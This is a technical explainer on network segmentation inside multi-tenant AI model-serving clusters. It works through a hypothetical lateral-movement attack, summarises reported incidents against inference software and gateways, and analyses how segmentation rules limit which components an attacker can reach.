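# Network segmentation inside multi-model and multi-tenant AI services: containing an attacker after a compromise

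## The parts of a multi-model service and how an attack spreads between them

Network segmentation divides a computer network into parts and restricts which parts may open connections to which. An attacker who takes over one program can usually use that program's network access to attack others, and segmentation contains the attacker by removing most of that access in advance. Companies first applied it to whole offices and data centres. Operators of AI services can also apply it inside a single service, between the programs that together answer a user's request.

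### Why one service is many programs

A model service looks to customers like one address that accepts prompts and returns answers, but there may be thousands of machines behind it. *FineServe* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied four months of traffic on a commercial platform that offers more than 60 models and runs on over 4,000 machines with roughly 10,000 graphics processors (GPUs). Demand followed a different pattern for each kind of model. Requests for small models jumped sharply from one second to the next, and in some hours the busiest 5% of seconds carried 15 to 18% of the requests. Requests for the largest models came in bigger, smoother bursts. Running each model in its own server program lets the operator add copies of only the model in demand, instead of duplicating every model to get more capacity for one.

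Another reason to split a service into parts is that they need different hardware. Many services look up relevant documents before the model writes its answer. They index the documents as vectors in a database called a vector store. Each vector is a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings have vectors that are close together. According to *HedraRAG* (2025), the language model runs only on GPUs, while the lookup typically runs on ordinary processors because a large vector index needs more memory than GPUs can offer. Running both on one expensive machine therefore makes little sense.

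*AIBrix* (2025) describes an open-source framework with a gateway that receives requests and picks a server for each, inference engines that run the models, a shared cache of intermediate results, software that fetches and loads model files, and controllers that add servers as load rises. In the test system of *Beyond Microservices* (2026), the gateway reads the model's ID from each request's URL and forwards the request to a server for that model.

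Engineers call such parts microservices. *Cloud Native System for LLM Inference Serving* (2025) describes them as small modules that can operate, be deployed and scale independently. Splitting a service this way creates a lot of internal network traffic, because the modules connect to each other over the network where a single large program would use function calls. One user request may set off several of these connections. Chandramouli and Butcher (2023), in *A Zero Trust Architecture Model for Access Control in Cloud-Native Applications*, treat such network calls as part of what defines a cloud-native application. Connections between components inside a service are called *east-west traffic*, and connections that enter or leave the service are called *north-south traffic*.

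### Containers, pods, nodes, clusters and namespaces

Kubernetes is open-source software that starts, places and restarts programs across many machines. Both AIBrix and the *Beyond Microservices* test system run on it, and much of the practical writing on segmentation is written for readers who know its terms.

A *container* is a program packaged with the files and libraries it needs. It runs as a process isolated from other containers, but it shares the machine's kernel with them. The kernel is the core of the operating system, which manages memory, files and network access. A *pod* is the smallest unit that Kubernetes can start. Kubernetes' *Pods* defines it as one or more containers with shared storage and network resources. A pod often holds one main program and a helper; AIBrix, for example, places a small management program next to each inference engine. A *node* is the physical or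 virtual machine on which pods run, and a *cluster* is a set of nodes that, according to Google Cloud, "can be treated together as a single entity". The *control plane* comprises the interfaces that create, configure and delete components, so whoever controls it can change everything else.

A *namespace* is a named group of objects within a cluster. Two teams can each have a pod called "server" if the pods are in different namespaces, and an administrator can limit a team's permissions to its own namespace. A namespace does not by itself restrict network traffic. O'Reilly's *Network Segmentation* warns that every pod can communicate with every other pod regardless of namespace.

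### An example service with fourteen connections

The example in this section is a small service with two tenants, A and B. A *tenant* is a customer or team whose data, models and code the operator must keep from other tenants on a shared service. Kubernetes has no built-in tenant object, and Kubernetes' *Multi-tenancy* notes that tenants may be teams in one company, who often trust each other to some extent, or outside customers of a software vendor. Tenants A and B are outside customers with no reason to trust each other.

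The service consists of eight components, each in its own pod:

- The gateway receives users' requests, checks their access keys and forwards each request to the right model server.
- Model server A and model server B each run the model of one tenant.
- Vector store A and vector store B each hold the documents of one tenant.
- The upload worker opens and converts the model files that either tenant uploads, and saves the results.
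- The weight store holds model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, for both tenants.
- The monitoring system collects load figures and error counts from everything else.

These components need fourteen connections to do their work.

| Component that opens the connection | Components it connects to | Purpose | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Model server A, model server B | Pass on users' requests | 2 |
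| Model server A | Vector store A, weight store | Look up documents, load the model | 2 |
| Model server B | Vector store B, weight store | Look up documents, load the model | 2 |
| Upload worker | Weight store | Save converted files | 1 |
| Monitoring system | Gateway, model servers A and B, vector stores A and B, upload worker, weight store | Collect measurements | 7 |

Model server A never needs to open a connection to the gateway, because it replies over the one the gateway opened. The vector stores and the weight store only respond to requests and open no connections. Users' requests to the gateway and files uploaded to the worker come from outside the service, so they are north-south traffic and don't count among the fourteen.

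Each of the eight components could call the other seven, which makes 56 possible connections. The service has no use for 42 of them.

### The flat network default

A newly installed Kubernetes cluster permits all 56. According to Kubernetes' *Services, Load Balancing, and Networking*, every pod gets its own cluster-wide address and can communicate directly with any other pod, on the same node or a different one, unless somebody has deliberately segmented the network. Engineers call an unsegmented network like this flat.

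In older container systems, containers on different machines had no automatic connection, so administrators often had to link them explicitly. Kubernetes was designed to remove that chore by making pods behave like ordinary machines on one network. A developer can add a ninth component to the example service, and it can connect to the other eight immediately.

An intruder can use the same openness. Kubernetes does not restrict connections between pods until an administrator writes a network policy, an object that specifies which pods may connect to which. Kubernetes' *Network Policies* calls a pod "non-isolated" until a policy selects it, and isolation applies separately to the connections the pod opens and those it receives. In October 2025, CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, made the same point about AI workloads, comparing the default cluster to an open office where an attacker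 who has compromised one pod can roam freely.

### One attacker, starting from the upload worker

In *lateral movement*, an attacker moves from a compromised component to others inside the same environment. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attackers' techniques, describes a common pattern in which the intruder explores the network to find a target, then moves through several systems and accounts to reach it. A hypothetical attack on the example service follows that pattern.

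The attacker holds an ordinary account with tenant A and wants tenant B's documents. The upload worker is a natural place to start because it opens untrusted files. The attacker uploads a malformed file that exploits a flaw in the worker's file-reading code, which lets them run their own code inside the worker's container. So far the damage is limited to the files passing through the worker and any passwords or keys it holds.

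The attacker next explores the cluster. The cluster's name service translates component names into addresses, and by default it answers lookups for every namespace. The attacker can therefore find vector store B even if the operator has put tenant B's components in a separate namespace.

The worker doesn't need to connect to vector store B, and the connection between them is one of the 42 that the service never uses, but the flat network still allows it. Suppose the operator never set a password on the vector store because they assumed only model server B would call it. The attacker then reads tenant B's documents two steps after the upload, without touching tenant B's model server or the gateway.

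If the vector store requires a password, the attacker can try other routes. The worker can also reach model server B directly, which skips the gateway and any controls it enforces. In AIBrix, for example, the gateway limits request rates and keeps workloads apart. A flaw in the model server's software might let the attacker take over model server B, which must hold the password to vector store B. The monitoring system and the weight store are other ways in.

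Besides an open connection, each step of this attack needed a missing password, a software flaw or a stolen credential, and a well-maintained service has fewer of those. But in a flat network the attacker can try all seven neighbours and needs only one of them to be weak, so the safety of tenant B's documents depends on components that have nothing to do with tenant B. If the network allowed only the fourteen necessary connections, the worker could open just one, to the weight store. The malformed file would still work, but the attacker would no longer have a direct route to vector store B.

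### What segmentation does that other defences do not

A *segment* is one or more components with rules that restrict their connections to the rest of the service. *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), observes that segments usually group related things. In the example service, model server A and vector store A could form one segment, tenant B's model server and vector store could form another, and each of the four shared components could have its own. Four other defences are easy to confuse with segmentation, and the attack from the upload worker shows how they differ.

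A perimeter firewall filters north-south traffic, which crosses the border between the service and the internet. It would have blocked the attacker from connecting to vector store B directly from the internet. But it let the malformed file in because the service accepts uploads, and it could not filter the attacker's later connections because they never crossed the border.

Password authentication is well worth having on the vector store because it blocks a worker that doesn't have the password. However, the vector store's own software usually checks the password after the connection has opened. An attacker with a stolen password passes the check, and one who knows of a flaw in the login code may not need a password. Segmentation blocks the connection before it reaches that software. When a connection is permitted, though, basic network rules let the worker reach the weight store whatever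 it requests, and only checks in the weight store itself can refuse a particular request.

Encryption keeps others from reading traffic in transit, but clusters often lack it. According to Kubernetes, traffic between pods is unencrypted by default, and a program on a compromised node can intercept it. CNCF points out that the popular model-serving programs Ollama, vLLM and LiteLLM come with an unencrypted web server. However, an encrypted connection from the worker to vector store B would still have delivered the documents to the attacker.

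Sandboxing limits what a compromised program can do to the machine it runs on. Containers on a node share a kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can let an attacker break out of one container and reach everything else on the node. A sandbox adds a stronger barrier, for example by giving each pod its own virtual machine. It does not restrict network access, so a sandboxed worker can call vector store B as easily as an ordinary one. Segmentation restricts connections between pods, but it does not stop an attacker from breaking out onto the node, because a breakout does not use those connections. CISA presents segmentation as an addition to an organisation's other controls, not a replacement for them.

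### From the perimeter to the inside

Segmentation inside a service developed because perimeter defenses proved inadequate. *Microsegmented Cloud Network Architecture Using Open-Source Tools for a Zero Trust Foundation* (Arora and Hastings, 2024) recounts that, until recently, most company networks had firewalls at the edge but mostly free communication inside, so an intruder who compromised one machine met few barriers to reaching others. Administrators made only coarse internal divisions, such as a zone for internet-facing servers or a boundary between development and production. Zero-trust security design assumes that breaches will happen, so a program should not be trusted just because it is on the internal network. In January 2022 the US Office of Management and Budget made this approach federal policy and told agencies to isolate their environments so that an intruder in one application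 could not easily move to others. CISA uses the term microsegmentation for the finer division that followed, in which a server can communicate only with the servers it needs for its work. Chandramouli and Butcher consider rules about network addresses insufficient even then, and want operators to add rules about the identity of the calling program. A default Kubernetes cluster behind a firewall resembles the older company networks because it is open on the inside, and Google Cloud's *Best practices for AI workload security on GKE* advises operators to deny traffic between pods unless an application specifically needs it.

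## Why model-serving components need to be separated

The argument for segmenting a model service has three premises: an attacker will eventually take over one of its components, the components differ in how exposed they are and how much an attacker gains from them, and few of them need to connect to each other. If these hold, an operator can block most internal connections without breaking anything, and an attacker who gets into an exposed component will often be unable to connect to the valuable ones.

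The argument for separating components depends on all three premises. If operators could keep all attackers out, rules restricting traffic between components would have no attacker to contain. If all components held the same data and were equally easy to attack, compromising one would give an intruder most of what they wanted. And if every component had to call every other, there would be no connections to block.

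Operators of a service with many components should expect at least one to be compromised. Suppose each of the eight components in the example service has a 5% chance of being compromised in a given year, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one is compromised is then 1 − 0.95^8, or about 34%, in one year and 1 − 0.95^24, or about 71%, over three years. The 5% is invented, and independence is unrealistic, since model servers A and B probably run the same software. Shared flaws make the chance of at least one compromise somewhat lower, but they also mean that an attacker who compromises one model server can probably compromise the other the same way.

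### Model files and customers' code

Most web services try not to run code from strangers, but AI services often have to. Many PyTorch models are saved in Python's pickle format, which stores the model's numbers along with instructions for rebuilding it. A program that loads the file normally follows those instructions, including any that an attacker has added. Newer formats such as safetensors hold only data, but some models come with custom Python code and won't load without it. TechRadar's *Supply chain threats highlight security gaps in LLMs and AI* mentions investigations that found up to a hundred potentially malicious models on Hugging Face, the best-known public library of models.

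Some services also let customers run their own programs, as SAP's AI Core does with training jobs. An attacker can start running code on such a service with only an account, without exploiting a software flaw.

In April 2024, researchers at the security company Wiz showed how an attacker could use an uploaded model to compromise Hugging Face's hosted service for trying out models. They uploaded a pickle model containing hidden code and asked the service to run it, which gave them control of a program inside a Kubernetes cluster on Amazon's cloud. That program could connect to the cloud's metadata service, an internal address where a machine gets its credentials. With the node's credentials, the researchers could explore the cluster and read some of its secrets. Wiz concluded that an attacker could have gone on to reach other customers' models.

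Wiz recommended cutting pods off from the metadata service. Hugging Face fixed the problems and introduced cloud configuration checks, vulnerability scanning and yearly penetration tests. It still accepted pickle files because many users depended on them. This is defensible only if the program that loads a file can do little harm, which depends partly on what that program can connect to.

### Flaws in inference engines

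An operator who loads only trusted models still has to process requests from strangers. In early 2026 the developers of the inference engine vLLM fixed a flaw, rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity, that let an attacker take over a server without logging in by sending it a link to a malicious video. In late 2025 they fixed another flaw, in the code that unpacks arrays of numbers sent by users. An attacker could use it to crash the server or possibly run code on it.

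In August 2025 Wiz described a similar problem in Nvidia's Triton Inference Server, where an attacker without credentials could combine three flaws to take control of the server. An error message revealed the name of a private memory area, and the attacker could then use Triton's own functions to read and change its contents.

This kind of software has many more flaws. *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* (Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues) counts 2,130 AI-related vulnerabilities disclosed in 2025, 34.6% more than the year before. Nearly half of those with a severity score were rated high or critical. Some of the increase may be due to more people looking for flaws, and a disclosed flaw has not necessarily been exploited. However, there is direct evidence of attacks on gateways and model-management servers.

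### The LiteLLM and MLflow attacks of 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that companies place between their applications and model providers. In August, Microsoft (2026) reconstructed an attack on a LiteLLM gateway. The attackers probably combined two flaws, one that let a logged-in user run commands and another that weakened the login check. They then read the settings the gateway had received at startup, which included keys for model providers, the gateway's master key and the login details for its database. They used those login details to connect to the database, a separate component on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and copied its records of models and user keys. They also installed a cryptocurrency miner and left themselves a way back in.

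Rules between components would not have blocked the attackers' lateral movement to the database, because the gateway needs its database. Rules on outgoing traffic might have done more, because the attackers sent the stolen keys over the internet to their own servers. Microsoft recommends a *default deny* policy for such traffic, which blocks every connection unless a rule allows it. Under that policy, a LiteLLM gateway could connect only to its model providers and the few other services it uses.

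Microsoft describes two more cases in the same report. In RAGFlow, which looks up documents for language models, attackers altered the program to send them each provider key a user entered. In Kestra, which runs automated workflows, attackers gained access to the interface that controls the other containers on the machine and read secrets from those containers' settings. Network rules between the containers would not have prevented them from reading those secrets.

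The attacks on MLflow, a platform for managing models from training to deployment, depended much more on the network. The flaw they exploited became public on 2 August 2026, according to Cyber Daily's *Patch now! Hackers targeting critical vulnerability in AI engineering platform MLflow* (2026). Arghire explains in *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* that the flaw allowed server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests to addresses the attacker chooses. MLflow also returned the responses to the attacker, who didn't need to log in. Attacks began within hours of the flaw receiving its official catalogue number, and CISA gave US federal agencies two weeks to install the fix.

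An attacker could use this flaw to exploit the MLflow server's network access without running any code on the server, so what they could steal depended on which addresses the server could connect to. The security firm WatchTowr saw attackers go directly to the cloud metadata service, as Wiz had done at Hugging Face, and take credentials from it. If the server did not need the metadata service for its own work, a rule blocking that connection would have prevented the theft even without a patch.

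### How many AI servers are open to attack

*The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers at the company Mysterium VPN surveyed the internet and found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints. Only 2% had an HTTP authentication gate, which demands credentials before the server answers at all. Some of the others may have had their own login page, so the figure does not show that 98% were open to anyone.

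Other scans suggest that the share of exposed servers without authentication varies widely by product. Marr, in *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, found no authentication on 1,652 of more than 5,200 exposed servers for Ollama, a program for running models on one's own hardware, and on 24 of more than 12,000 for the chat interface Open WebUI. Totals also depend on which software a survey includes. Hinton (2026), in *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers*, reports that the scanning company Censys counted 267,915 servers exposing AI-related software in July 2026, up 63% in nine months. Censys cautions that exposure doesn't prove a system is vulnerable or compromised.

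There is better evidence that attackers use open model servers. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* that the security company Rapid7 read the lists of installed models on 7,675 open Ollama servers in November 2026 and found signs of outside access on 4,209 of them (54.8%). The signs included markers left by strangers and models loaded from bare IP addresses. Lenhard (2026), in *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network*, describes 14 decoy servers imitating LiteLLM, vLLM and Ollama. The first malicious request came within five hours, and the decoys received 426,832 requests in four weeks. About three quarters of these only gathered information, for example by asking for a list of models or a version number.

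These figures all describe servers exposed directly to the internet. A professional operator puts its model servers behind a gateway, which lowers the risk from outside. But the software is often the same, and vLLM and LiteLLM both start without authentication unless the operator sets a key. In a flat network, an attacker who controls one pod may therefore find the neighbouring model servers as open as the ones in the surveys.

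### What an attacker gains from each component

In the example service, the components that are easiest to attack mostly hold less than the ones behind them.

| Component | Who can send it input | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Anyone on the internet | Users' access keys, prompts and answers in transit, provider keys if it also uses outside models |
| Upload worker | Any tenant, by uploading a file | Files being converted, a credential for the weight store |
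| Model server A or B | Users, through the gateway | One tenant's weights, prompts and answers, the password to that tenant's vector store |
| Vector store A or B | One model server | One tenant's documents |
| Weight store | Model servers and the upload worker | Both tenants' weights |
| Monitoring system | All other components, through their measurements | Load figures and error counts, and any prompts that end up in error messages |

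Prompts can themselves be worth stealing. In 2026 the researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that attackers had stolen prompts from three companies that host models. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) more cautiously refers to "a breach or misuse". If a provider's own staff misused the prompts, segmentation would have helped little, since staff can have legitimate access to the model servers.

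Stolen documents can expose people who never used the service. In 2024, Legit Security found hundreds of unsecured language-model servers and vector databases leaking data such as emails, financial records and API keys, according to the OECD's *Sensitive Data Exposed by Unsecured AI Systems* (2024). A thief can sell stolen model weights or run them without paying for the training. API keys for model providers are the easiest to turn into money, because the thief can run models at the victim's expense.

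The gateway is an exception because it is the most exposed component and also holds sensitive data. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (2026) reports that Wiz scanned 3,074 LiteLLM gateways in February 2026 and found that 294 accepted the example administrator key from the setup guide. For 191 of those, the operator had set no key at all. An administrator can read every provider key on the gateway and every prompt that passes through it. Segmentation can keep an intruder with this access away from the vector stores, but it can't protect the keys and prompts on the gateway itself. Microsoft therefore advises operators to guard gateways as they would their most sensitive stores of secrets, and to move provider keys into a separate, managed store.

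### How few connections a service needs

The example service needs 14 of its 56 possible connections, or a quarter, and this share falls as the service grows. Suppose each new tenant adds one model server and one vector store, while all tenants share the other four components. With *t* tenants, the service has 4 + 2*t* components and (4 + 2*t*)(3 + 2*t*) possible connections, but it needs only 5*t* + 4 of them. Each tenant adds one connection from the gateway to its model server, two from the model server to its stores, and two from the monitoring system.

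| Tenants | Components | Possible connections | Necessary connections | Share necessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 56 | 14 | 25% |
| 10 | 24 | 552 | 54 | 10% |
| 50 | 104 | 10,712 | 254 | 2% |

The number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of tenants, but the number of necessary connections grows only in proportion to it, so a flat network allows more unnecessary connections as a service adds tenants.

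This works because each model server has a narrow job. The pattern is weaker for software designed to connect other systems. n8n, the most common product in the Censys count, links AI models to tools such as Slack, Google Drive and databases, and stores the credentials for them. Censys, quoted by Hinton, says a compromised n8n server "can expose far more than the platform itself". Any rules that let n8n function would also leave an attacker most of its connections.

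### Separating models and separating tenants

An operator may want to isolate models from each other even if one company owns all of them. A model that accepts video needs decoding software that a text-only model doesn't, which gives attackers more code to attack. An engineer may have recently downloaded an experimental model from someone nobody on the team knows. The weights of an unreleased model may be worth far more than those of a public one. In all these cases, the likely attacker is an outsider who gets in through the weakest model to reach another.

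In a multi-tenant service, the attacker may be a customer, as in the attack from the upload worker, who already has access that an outsider would have to break in to get. The attack also harms other tenants, who have no control over the risk, since tenant B can't inspect the files that tenant A uploads or check whether the operator has patched the worker.

Separating tenants and separating models require different network boundaries. If tenant A ran three models on the same documents, tenant separation would allow all three to share a segment with vector store A, whereas model separation would put them in separate segments. If both tenants used the same model on one shared server, model separation would require no further division, but both tenants' prompts would be in the memory of a single program, which network rules cannot divide. The operator would have to run a copy for each tenant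 or rely on the engine to keep the prompts apart.

### Does a single trusted team need internal walls?

A team that runs several models of its own might reasonably ask why it should separate them. Nobody on the team wants to attack anyone else, and everyone may already have permission to read all the data. Each network rule can also break a deployment. Some AI tools make a similar assumption about trust. The Hacker News notes that LiteLLM treats its administrators as trusted and that its security policy excludes attacks that depend on a setup mistake. SC Media reports that Ray, a framework for spreading AI work across many machines, came without authentication by default, and that its creators argued security was the user's responsibility.

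Even a team whose members trust each other has reason to distrust the software they install. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM in the public repository for Python packages. VPN Central's *LiteLLM PyPI breach exposed AI credentials after attackers pushed malicious versions* relays the project's warning that any system that installed or ran them may have exposed its credentials. A routine update could therefore have let the attackers in even if a team had no hostile members and no internet-facing server.

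The Ray attacks were larger, but they are weaker evidence for internal segmentation. In the ShadowRay campaign, which researchers uncovered in early 2024, attackers breached thousands of servers. Many organisations had exposed Ray directly to the internet, and an ordinary perimeter firewall would have protected those servers.

How much a team gains from separating its components depends on how different they are. If three model servers run the same engine with the same credentials and documents, an attacker who compromises one gains little from reaching the other two, so separating them is probably not worth the trouble. Separation matters more when an experimental model runs next to one that handles customers' medical records. Even a team with three identical servers would benefit from restricting the upload worker to the weight store and limiting which internet addresses the gateway and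 model servers can connect to. These rules cover the components that handle untrusted input and still let the team's own models communicate freely with each other.

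## What containment means: the set of components an attacker can reach

An attacker who takes over a second component can use its connections as well as those of the first. The set of components the attacker can eventually reach is therefore a better guide to how far an attack can spread than the number of blocked connections. An operator can work out this set from the segmentation rules.

### Components, connections and paths

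The calculation treats the service as a directed graph. Each component is a point (node), and an arrow (edge) runs from one component to another if the rules let the first open a connection to the second. A path is a chain of edges that an attacker could follow.

The *reachable set* of a component contains all the other components that a path leads to. If *V* is the set of all components, the reachable set of a component *s* is

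*R(s)* = { *v* in *V* : *v* ≠ *s*, and at least one path leads from *s* to *v* }.

You can find the set of components an attacker can reach from *s* by hand by listing those that *s* can connect to directly, adding the ones those can connect to, and repeating until a round adds nothing new. Doing this for every starting point gives the transitive closure, a second graph with a direct edge wherever the first has a path. Software can do the same for a large cluster.

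In the example service, the gateway connects directly only to the two model servers, but its reachable set also includes both vector stores, because each model server can connect to its own vector store. A rule that stops the gateway from calling vector store A makes an attack harder, since the attacker must first take over model server A, but the documents remain reachable.

### Reachable pairs in the example service

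In the flat network, every component can connect directly to every other, which gives 56 ordered pairs of a starting component and a target. If the operator permits only the fourteen necessary connections, the number of pairs in which an attacker can still reach the target depends on which way an attack can travel along a connection.

If attacks travel only from a caller to the component it calls, there are 17 pairs in which an attacker in the first component can reach the second. Fourteen are direct connections, and the other three lead from the gateway through the model servers to the two vector stores and the weight store. An attacker in the upload worker can reach only the weight store. An attacker in one tenant's model server cannot reach the other tenant's model server or documents, but can reach the weight store, which holds both tenants' weights.

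An attacker who controls the weight store can also compromise model server B. The attacker can replace tenant B's weights with a pickle file containing hidden code, which runs when model server B loads the file. The network rules don't prevent this, because model server B opens the connection itself.

Adding an edge from the weight store to each model server raises the number of reachable pairs to 29 and removes the isolation between the tenants. The attacker in the upload worker can now reach tenant B's documents in three steps, through the weight store and model server B. An attacker in model server A can take the same route.

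Other connections might also carry an attack back to the caller. The gateway reads the model servers' answers, and the monitoring system reads measurements from all seven other components. A flaw in the code that reads these replies would let an attacker use a malformed reply to take over the program that requested it. If every connection can carry an attack both ways, all 56 pairs are reachable again, because an attacker anywhere can take over the monitoring system and from there any other component. The rules would still block 42 direct connections, but every reachable set would be as large as in the flat network.

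| Where the attack starts | Reachable if attacks go only from caller to called | Reachable if the weight store can also attack model servers | Reachable if every connection works both ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Model server A | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Model server B | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Vector store A | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Vector store B | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Upload worker | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Weight store | 0 | 4 | 7 |
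| Monitoring system | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Total | 17 | 29 | 56 |

The software at both ends of each connection determines which column applies. If the model servers accept only safetensors files, for example, an attacker who controls the weight store can attack the servers only through a flaw in the code that loads the files.

### A separate weight store for each tenant

The weight store is a *shared service*, a component that several segments are allowed to use. If the operator replaces it with a separate weight store for each tenant, an attacker who starts on model server A can reach only weight store A and vector store A, even if the attacker can move from a weight store to the model servers that load its files. The same is true for tenant B, so an attacker can no longer get from one model server to the other.

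The upload worker can still reach both tenants' stores because it converts and saves files for both. An attacker who takes over the worker can plant a file in weight store B and continue to tenant B's documents as before. The operator therefore has to split the worker as well, either by running one for each tenant or by starting a fresh one for every upload and letting it connect only to the uploading tenant's store.

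With two stores and two workers, the service has ten components, 17 necessary connections and 90 possible pairs. Tenant A's worker can reach weight store A, model server A and vector store A. The attacker who uploaded a malformed file through tenant A's account would find only tenant A's data.

This design has 29 reachable pairs, the same number as with the shared weight store, but none connects one tenant's components to the other's. An operator who looked only at the total would miss this improvement.

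The gateway and the monitoring system still connect to both tenants. If attacks can travel back to callers, they reconnect the tenants, and all 90 pairs are reachable. To close that route, the operator would need a separate gateway and monitoring system for each tenant, which amounts to running two separate services.

### How likely a reachable component is to fall

A path in the graph means that the network would let an attack through, but the attacker still needs a weakness to exploit at each step. *Measuring Ransomware Lateral Movement Susceptibility via Privilege-Weighted Adjacency Matrix Exponentiation* (Tyagi and Murugesan, 2025) gives each connection a probability that an attacker can use it to move on, and multiplies the probabilities along a path. Where several routes lead to the same target, it calculates the chance that at least one works. For two routes with probabilities *p*₁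 and *p*₂, this is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂).

Tyagi and Murugesan's smallest example has three servers. A web server and an application server can connect to each other, and the application server can also connect to a database. By the yes-or-no definition, the web server can reach the database. In their model, the first step of any attack is certain to succeed, but a later step from the application server to the database has a 30% chance, so an attacker who starts at the web server reaches the database 30% of the time. Averaged over the three starting points, the attacker compromises 70% of the servers, compared with 78% if every reachable server is compromised. Tyagi and Murugesan prove that the yes-or-no result is always an upper limit on their model's prediction.

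By the same arithmetic, blocking direct connections helps even when a longer route remains. Suppose each component independently has a 10% chance of a weakness that the attacker can exploit. In the flat network the upload worker has seven neighbours, and the chance that at least one of them has such a weakness is 1 − 0.9^7, or about 52%. If the worker can connect only to the weight store, the attacker's chance of taking a first step falls to 10%. The chance of getting through the weight store and model server B to vector store B is 0.1%, because all three must have a weakness.

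The routes may well not be independent, and Tyagi and Murugesan acknowledge that a single stolen credential can open several at once. Their probabilities are illustrative, and both work for ColorTokens, which sells segmentation software. Nobody knows the real probabilities for a given service, so an operator whose tenants don't trust each other is safer designing for the upper limit.

### Two real networks before and after segmentation

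Basta, Ikram and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Zero-Trust Micro-segmentation Network Security Strategy*, applied these definitions to two real networks, one at a university and one at a care organisation. They compared the flat and segmented versions of each network by counting direct connections and reachable pairs, measuring how central individual hosts were, examining the paths an attacker could take to a target, and computing a risk score.

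At the university, segmentation cut the permitted connections by more than 95%, from 90,000 to 4,045, but the number of reachable pairs fell by only 5.6%. (The 90,000 is the square of 300 hosts, so it includes each host's connection to itself, but this hardly affects the result.) The average host could still reach about 283 of the 300. At the care organisation, the number of reachable pairs fell by 27.3%. The shortest attack path was two steps both before and after segmentation, and the computed risk fell by about 20% on average.

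One author works for ditno, a segmentation vendor, which has no obvious reason to understate what segmentation achieves. The small fall in reachable pairs is therefore more believable than a large one would have been. The 20% figure deserves less weight because it comes from a model rather than observed attacks.

A network can lose nearly all its connections and still let an attacker get from almost any computer to any other. For example, imagine two networks of 100 computers, each with 99 of the 4,950 possible connections, where attacks can travel both ways along every connection. In one, a central server connects to each of the other 99 computers, so an attacker can get from any computer to any other in at most two steps. The other is divided into 33 separate groups of three, with one computer left over. The members of each group all connect to each other, so an attacker can reach at most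 two other computers.

In *How segmented is my network?*, Dube (2026) proposes a measure called segmentedness, the share of pairs that the rules prevent from connecting directly. Both imaginary networks would score 98%. Dube states that the measure ignores attacks through intermediaries, so it can't show whether a design contains an attacker. But it takes little work to estimate, because testing 97 randomly chosen pairs gives the score to within ten percentage points at 95% confidence, however large the network is. An operator could repeat the test every few months to check whether the rules have loosened.

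Many of the paths through a network can run through one well-connected host, so removing access to it reduces reachability far more than removing the same number of connections elsewhere. *Enterprise Cyber Resiliency Against Lateral Movement* (2019) modelled which user accounts could log in to which machines, and removed permissions for the best-connected machines first. Removing 15% of the permissions cut reachability to nearly a third of its original value, though some people then needed extra accounts to do their work. In the university's network, removing 95% of the links achieved little, but the two results aren't directly comparable because these permissions concern logins and not network connections. In the example service, the monitoring system and the weight store are the components to look at first.

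### Measurements since 2021

More recent data suggest that most company networks are still close to flat. Zero Networks' *2026 Lateral Movement Exposure Report* (2026) covers one month of activity in 312 company environments. From a single compromised host, an attacker could connect directly to a median of 85% of internal systems and reach practically all of them in two steps. Of the monitored servers, 87% accepted remote-login connections from many places inside the network. The figures come from Zero Networks' own monitoring, and the company sells segmentation products, so it has an interest in reporting large numbers. The two-step figure is plausible, though, because a host that can connect directly to 85% of internal systems has many possible intermediaries for reaching the rest.

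Companies probably use only a small part of this access. Dube analysed Cisco's records of which computers communicated with each other in a set of company networks over several days. Even in the densest network, only about 10% of possible pairs had communicated, and in most networks the share was well below 5%. Some connections are needed only in emergencies and would not appear in such a short period. But the gap between 10% and 85% is wide enough to suggest that many companies could block most internal connections without anyone noticing.

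Bredesen and Mujeye (2025), in *Network Segmentation Security with the Implementation of Threats*, released simulated malware in two small networks of virtual machines, one flat and one segmented so that the attacker had no connections to use. The malware compromised every machine in the flat network and found none to attack in the segmented one. The result is clear for blocked connections, but a working service has to permit some, and the experiment offers little evidence about those.

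Ankrah (2026), in *Implementing Micro-Segmentation in a Legacy Enterprise Lab Network*, came closer to a working service by modelling a Windows network whose file, web and database servers depended on each other. Ankrah compared a flat version with one that permitted only the necessary connections and another that also restricted administrators' access by role. Ankrah measured permitted connections, reachable hosts and the number of steps to them, and found a "material reduction in internal reachability" with a manageable loss of performance. All of these measurements come from company networks or laboratory copies of them. A model service has fewer kinds of component, each with a narrower job, so it should be easier to segment well.

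### The containment argument

The claim that segmentation contains a compromise rests on five premises:

1. The rules allow only the connections the service needs.
2. The attacker cannot switch the rules off.
3. Permitted connections do not carry the attack onward.
4. Stolen credentials open no other route.
5. Separated components share nothing but the network.

If all five premises hold, an attacker who takes over a component stays in its segment. Premises 2, 4 and 5 leave permitted connections as the only way out, and premise 3 means the attacker can't use those either. Premise 1 keeps the permitted connections few enough for an operator to check premise 3 for each one. If premise 3 fails for a connection, the attacker can use it to leave the segment, but can get no further than the components in the reachable set.

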